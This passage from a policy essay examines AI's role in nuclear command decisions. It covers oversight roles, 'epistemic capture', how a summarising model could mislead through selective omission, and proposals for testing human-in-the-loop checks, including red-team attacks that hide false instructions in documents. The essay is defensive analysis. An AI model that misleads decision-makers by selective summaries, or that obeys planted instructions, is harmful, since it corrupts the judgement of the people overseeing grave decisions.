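6. Decide whether to wait. Software can say when the next radar report will arrive and how much it could change the estimate. It cannot settle how much risk to accept in the meantime. Nor can its own stated confidence show whether that confidence deserves trust.

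7. Authorise or refuse. A program can confirm that an order has the right format and comes from the right person. It cannot make the order lawful. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order to launch was illegal, and that the two of them would then look for a lawful option. Refusal also has to be practical. If a screen is already counting down to an automatic step, an officer can technically refuse but has to fight the equipment to do it.

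8. Answer for the result. AI can keep an exact record of what appeared on which screen and who accepted it, which would have settled most of the open questions about Minab. It cannot resign, stand trial or lose an election. After a nuclear war this might not matter much to anyone, but accountability also applies to false alarms, to badly chosen settings and to the officials who bought the software. For those it requires somebody to publish the record.

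### The officer, the commander and the president

No single person could do all of this in the time available, and the American system does not require it. The first two tasks belong mainly to the warning officer, who is closest to the raw data and has perhaps two or three minutes to judge whether they are real. In 1983 Petrov also reasoned about how the United States would start a war, because he had almost nothing else to go on. A good system would give its officers better evidence and leave judgments about the enemy's intentions to people who know more about them.

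The commander of NORAD takes on the third and fourth tasks when assessing the warning, and also has to pass doubts up the chain of command. If the satellite crew is convinced and the radar crew is not, the president needs to know that they disagree, which a single figure of 70 per cent would hide. The head of Strategic Command, who advises on responses, has a similar duty to explain which options the planners or their software left out, and why.

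The last four tasks fall to the president, though others share in them. Military staff can describe the consequences of waiting, and officers down the chain of command have to decide whether an order is lawful. But only the president can weigh the lives at stake and authorise a strike. A president who just approves the top item on a list has let somebody else perform the fifth and sixth tasks.

Dividing the work this way is safe only if each person does their share. Suppose a false warning has to get past an officer, a commander and a president, and each would catch half of all false warnings by checking independently. One in eight would get through. If the commander and the president rely on the officer instead, half would get through, even though three humans in the loop approved each one. Software makes this failure more likely when all three see the same screen.

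A president with only a few minutes cannot audit a sensor network, but can ask whether anyone has checked the warning without the software and what evidence will arrive next. A claim of certainty should prompt more questions. Nikita Lalwani, interviewed with Winter-Levy by 80,000 Hours, imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system is 100 per cent certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would accept it. He would have good reason not to. If a system located each of 100 launchers correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of finding them all (0.99¹⁰⁰). Even without understanding neural networks, the president can ask how many launchers the system could miss and still report success.

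### What commanders believe

John Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's AI centre, thinks the debate about launch authority has drawn attention away from a larger danger. In a speech in Washington, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argued that the most serious risks may come from AI that changes the information around a decision, speeds up the decision, acts on people's behalf, and shapes "what commanders believe to be true".

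His argument starts from the distinction in American doctrine between nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, and NC3, which is the equipment and procedures behind it. Promises such as the one made in 2024 protect the authority, but they have little effect on the equipment and none on the thousands of conventional and intelligence systems outside both. In his article from the year before, Shanahan described how errors in those outside systems could spread to the nuclear ones, and warned that leaders might not know that AI had influenced what they were reading.

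In a hypothetical example of this route, an image-recognition program mistakes a convoy of lorries for mobile missile launchers. A language model summarising the day's imagery writes that launchers have left their garrison. An analyst who knows that the same country is holding an exercise combines this with other reports in a note on possible preparations for war. A commander reads the note and raises the estimated likelihood of an attack. People made every decision and no AI touched a nuclear system, but by the end nobody connects the higher estimate to the images of the convoy.

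In the speech, Shanahan calls the deeper form of this danger "epistemic capture" and distinguishes it from automation bias, which he calls familiar. "Epistemic" means concerning knowledge, and the term most naturally means that people come to depend on AI for their whole picture of events, including the evidence they would need to doubt it. Someone with automation bias accepts a wrong answer that other evidence could correct. In epistemic capture, the other evidence has come through the same models, so the person can check carefully and still find only agreement.

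A model could mislead a reader through selection alone, without inventing anything. Suppose a file contains 30 independent reports, of which 12 point towards an attack and each double the odds of one, while the other 18 point away from it and each halve the odds. Together, the 30 reports divide the odds by 2⁶, or 64. A model that summarises only the most alarming material might keep five of the reports that point towards an attack and one that points away, which together multiply the odds by 2⁴, or 16. A reader who relied on that summary would put the odds about a thousand times too high, even though every sentence in it was true.

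Commanders have always relied on staff officers who decide what to leave out, and the KGB's reports on blood donors shaped the Soviet leadership's beliefs without a language model. Language models add two problems. If many agencies use the same few commercial models, their reports may contain the same errors, and agreement among agencies loses its value as confirmation. The origins of fluent text are also harder to judge than those of a telephone call, because a summary of solid evidence and a summary of rumours read much alike.

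It is uncertain how far this has already gone. In 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, and Saltini and colleagues think that advanced AI is very likely already being integrated. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. There is much less dispute about the outer systems. Scharre and Depp write that the Pentagon has given nuclear uses lower priority while it adopts AI for planning and intelligence analysis. Shanahan expects the trouble to begin in those two areas.

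### The case for better information

Others expect AI to make commanders' beliefs more accurate. The Federation of American Scientists concedes in its memo that more complete data could give early warning of a real attack and expose a false alarm, leaving leaders more time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) finds benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, but insists on human judgement in critical decisions. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* takes the position stated in its title. Even Shanahan grants that AI could improve early warning and arms control verification, though he thinks the harm from faster decisions and less human involvement would probably outweigh the benefits.

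This side can also point out that AI should be compared with real staffs, not ideal ones. *AI In The Line Of Fire* lists five pitfalls for people who make nuclear decisions with AI: overreliance, information overload, groupthink, misperception and unrecognised systemic bias. Only overreliance has much to do with machines. In 1983 both superpowers misread each other without AI, and the Minab school's wrong label was a human mistake in an ordinary database.

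The two sides could settle part of their disagreement by measurement. Let e be the share of assessments that are wrong when they reach a commander, and c the share of those errors that people catch. The errors that survive are then

e × (1 − c).

Suppose that staff working by hand get 10 per cent of assessments wrong and that reviewers catch half of these errors, leaving 5 per cent of assessments wrong and uncorrected. If AI cuts the initial error rate to 4 per cent but reviewers trust it so much that they catch only a tenth of the errors, 3.6 per cent of assessments remain wrong, which is still an improvement despite the automation bias. If AI cuts the initial error rate only to 6 per cent and reviewers still catch a tenth, 5.4 per cent remain wrong, and the commander receives more wrong assessments than without AI. Shanahan's opponents assume that AI will make assessments much more accurate,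 whereas Shanahan assumes that it will make reviewers much less vigilant.

The optimists may well be right about everyday intelligence, but the formula treats all errors alike, and the greatest danger in nuclear command comes from rare errors that affect many reports at once. A program could halve the number of ordinary mistakes while making one of these rare errors more likely, and the average would barely reflect the increase. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain knowledge and experience of it. That is plausible for planning tools, which staff use every week, but much less plausible for nuclear attack warning, where nobody has experience of a real attack.

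### Making the rule testable

The American rule currently contains no testable standard, so nobody can fail it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards, and there are several proposals for doing so.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo is the most detailed on testing. It proposes that Strategic Command, together with the nuclear weapons agency, the Pentagon's research agency and two policy offices, write a framework for assessing AI before it enters the nuclear enterprise. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would apply the framework. Testers would measure how often a model's output is confident but fabricated, using data like the data it would process in service. They would observe operators using the model while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also stage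 attacks on the software and its users together, for example by hiding false instructions in a document the model has to process.

Testing tired people is the best of these ideas, because most laboratory tests measure a model without the people who use it. But the memo sets no pass mark and does not say what would happen to a system that failed. Strategic Command would also help judge tools that its own staff want. The memo would add the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements for nuclear forces. This would bring in technical knowledge, but neither body is independent of the Pentagon, so someone outside it would need the power to stop a deployment.

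*Limits by function* are simpler to check, because an inspector can establish whether a type of program is present in a system far more easily than whether an officer exercised judgement. A government could ban learned models from authorising, composing or sending a launch order. It could allow AI freely in work such as modelling how warheads age, which the memo and Shanahan both describe as useful and low-risk. It could allow AI in warning and planning only under certain conditions, such as that the direct sensor feeds stay available.

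Such limits would not have covered the ship episode, because the analyst's model was part of a conventional operation and would not have been on any list of nuclear functions. Shanahan therefore wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. This is easy and worth doing, but the label would have to be kept when one report is copied into another, and it would have to be specific. Within a few years nearly every report may be marked "AI-assisted". A commander would learn more from a label stating whether a model had translated the intercepts or drawn the conclusion.

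*Tests before deployment* need to be larger than people expect. A command that wants to be 95 per cent confident that a summarising model leaves out a decisive report less than once in 1,000 files would need to test it on about 3,000 files without a single omission. A model that failed once in 1,000 would still have a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing that test. After only 100 files without an omission, the error rate could still be nearly 3 per cent. The result applies only to the version tested, so if the supplier updates the model every three months, the command has to repeat the test each time or stop installing the updates.

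Such tests show how the software performs, and *exercises in which the AI is wrong* show whether the human in the loop does anything. The measure is simple. Record how often a crew accepts the software's assessment when it is right, and how often when it is wrong. In this invented example the software is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and both accepting a wrong assessment and rejecting a right one count as mistakes:

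| Crew | Accepts right assessments | Accepts wrong assessments | Mistakes in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Checks against other sources | 95% | 30% | 7.5 |
| Rejects one in five, whatever the evidence | 80% | 80% | 26 |

The third crew does worst because it is no more likely to reject a wrong assessment than a right one, although it overrules the machine often enough to look independent. A crew adds something only if it rejects wrong assessments more often than right ones, which is the gap between the second and third columns. A command could set a minimum gap and decline to use a system whose crews fell short of it, which would make "human in the loop" a testable claim.

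Crews who expect planted errors will look for them, so tests would overstate how well they catch errors in normal work. Airport security partly solves this problem by having X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag, without telling screeners when. A warning centre could not safely do this on its live displays, since simulated data caused a false missile warning at NORAD in 1979, but it could mix rare errors into long, dull shifts on a separate training system.

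*Exercises without the AI* test whether people could still do the job after a failure or a cyberattack. Patriot's officers lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft because they rarely practised it. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and protect soldiers' skills as AI spreads, Frudd reports, but neither has passed. Commanders could start without a law by switching the software off in one exercise in four and recording how much longer the assessment takes. If crews cannot finish it before the missiles would land, the human in the loop depends on the software he or she is supposed to check.

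These exercises would not reassure a rival, who cannot watch them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials from nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Full reports are unlikely, because they would show an enemy which systems to attack or deceive. Governments could exchange test methods more easily than results. Bessent expects the United States and China to share such methods, which could include the exercise with planted errors. China would then learn that American crews are scored on the exercise, but not how they scored.

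The same article urges nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation. The usual argument for this is the danger of false alarms, but such plans also affect whether a human in the loop can work at all. If the eight tasks take 20 minutes and a president has ten, some tasks will be skipped, and better tests can only show which ones. A president who does not have to launch before the warheads arrive could do all eight.
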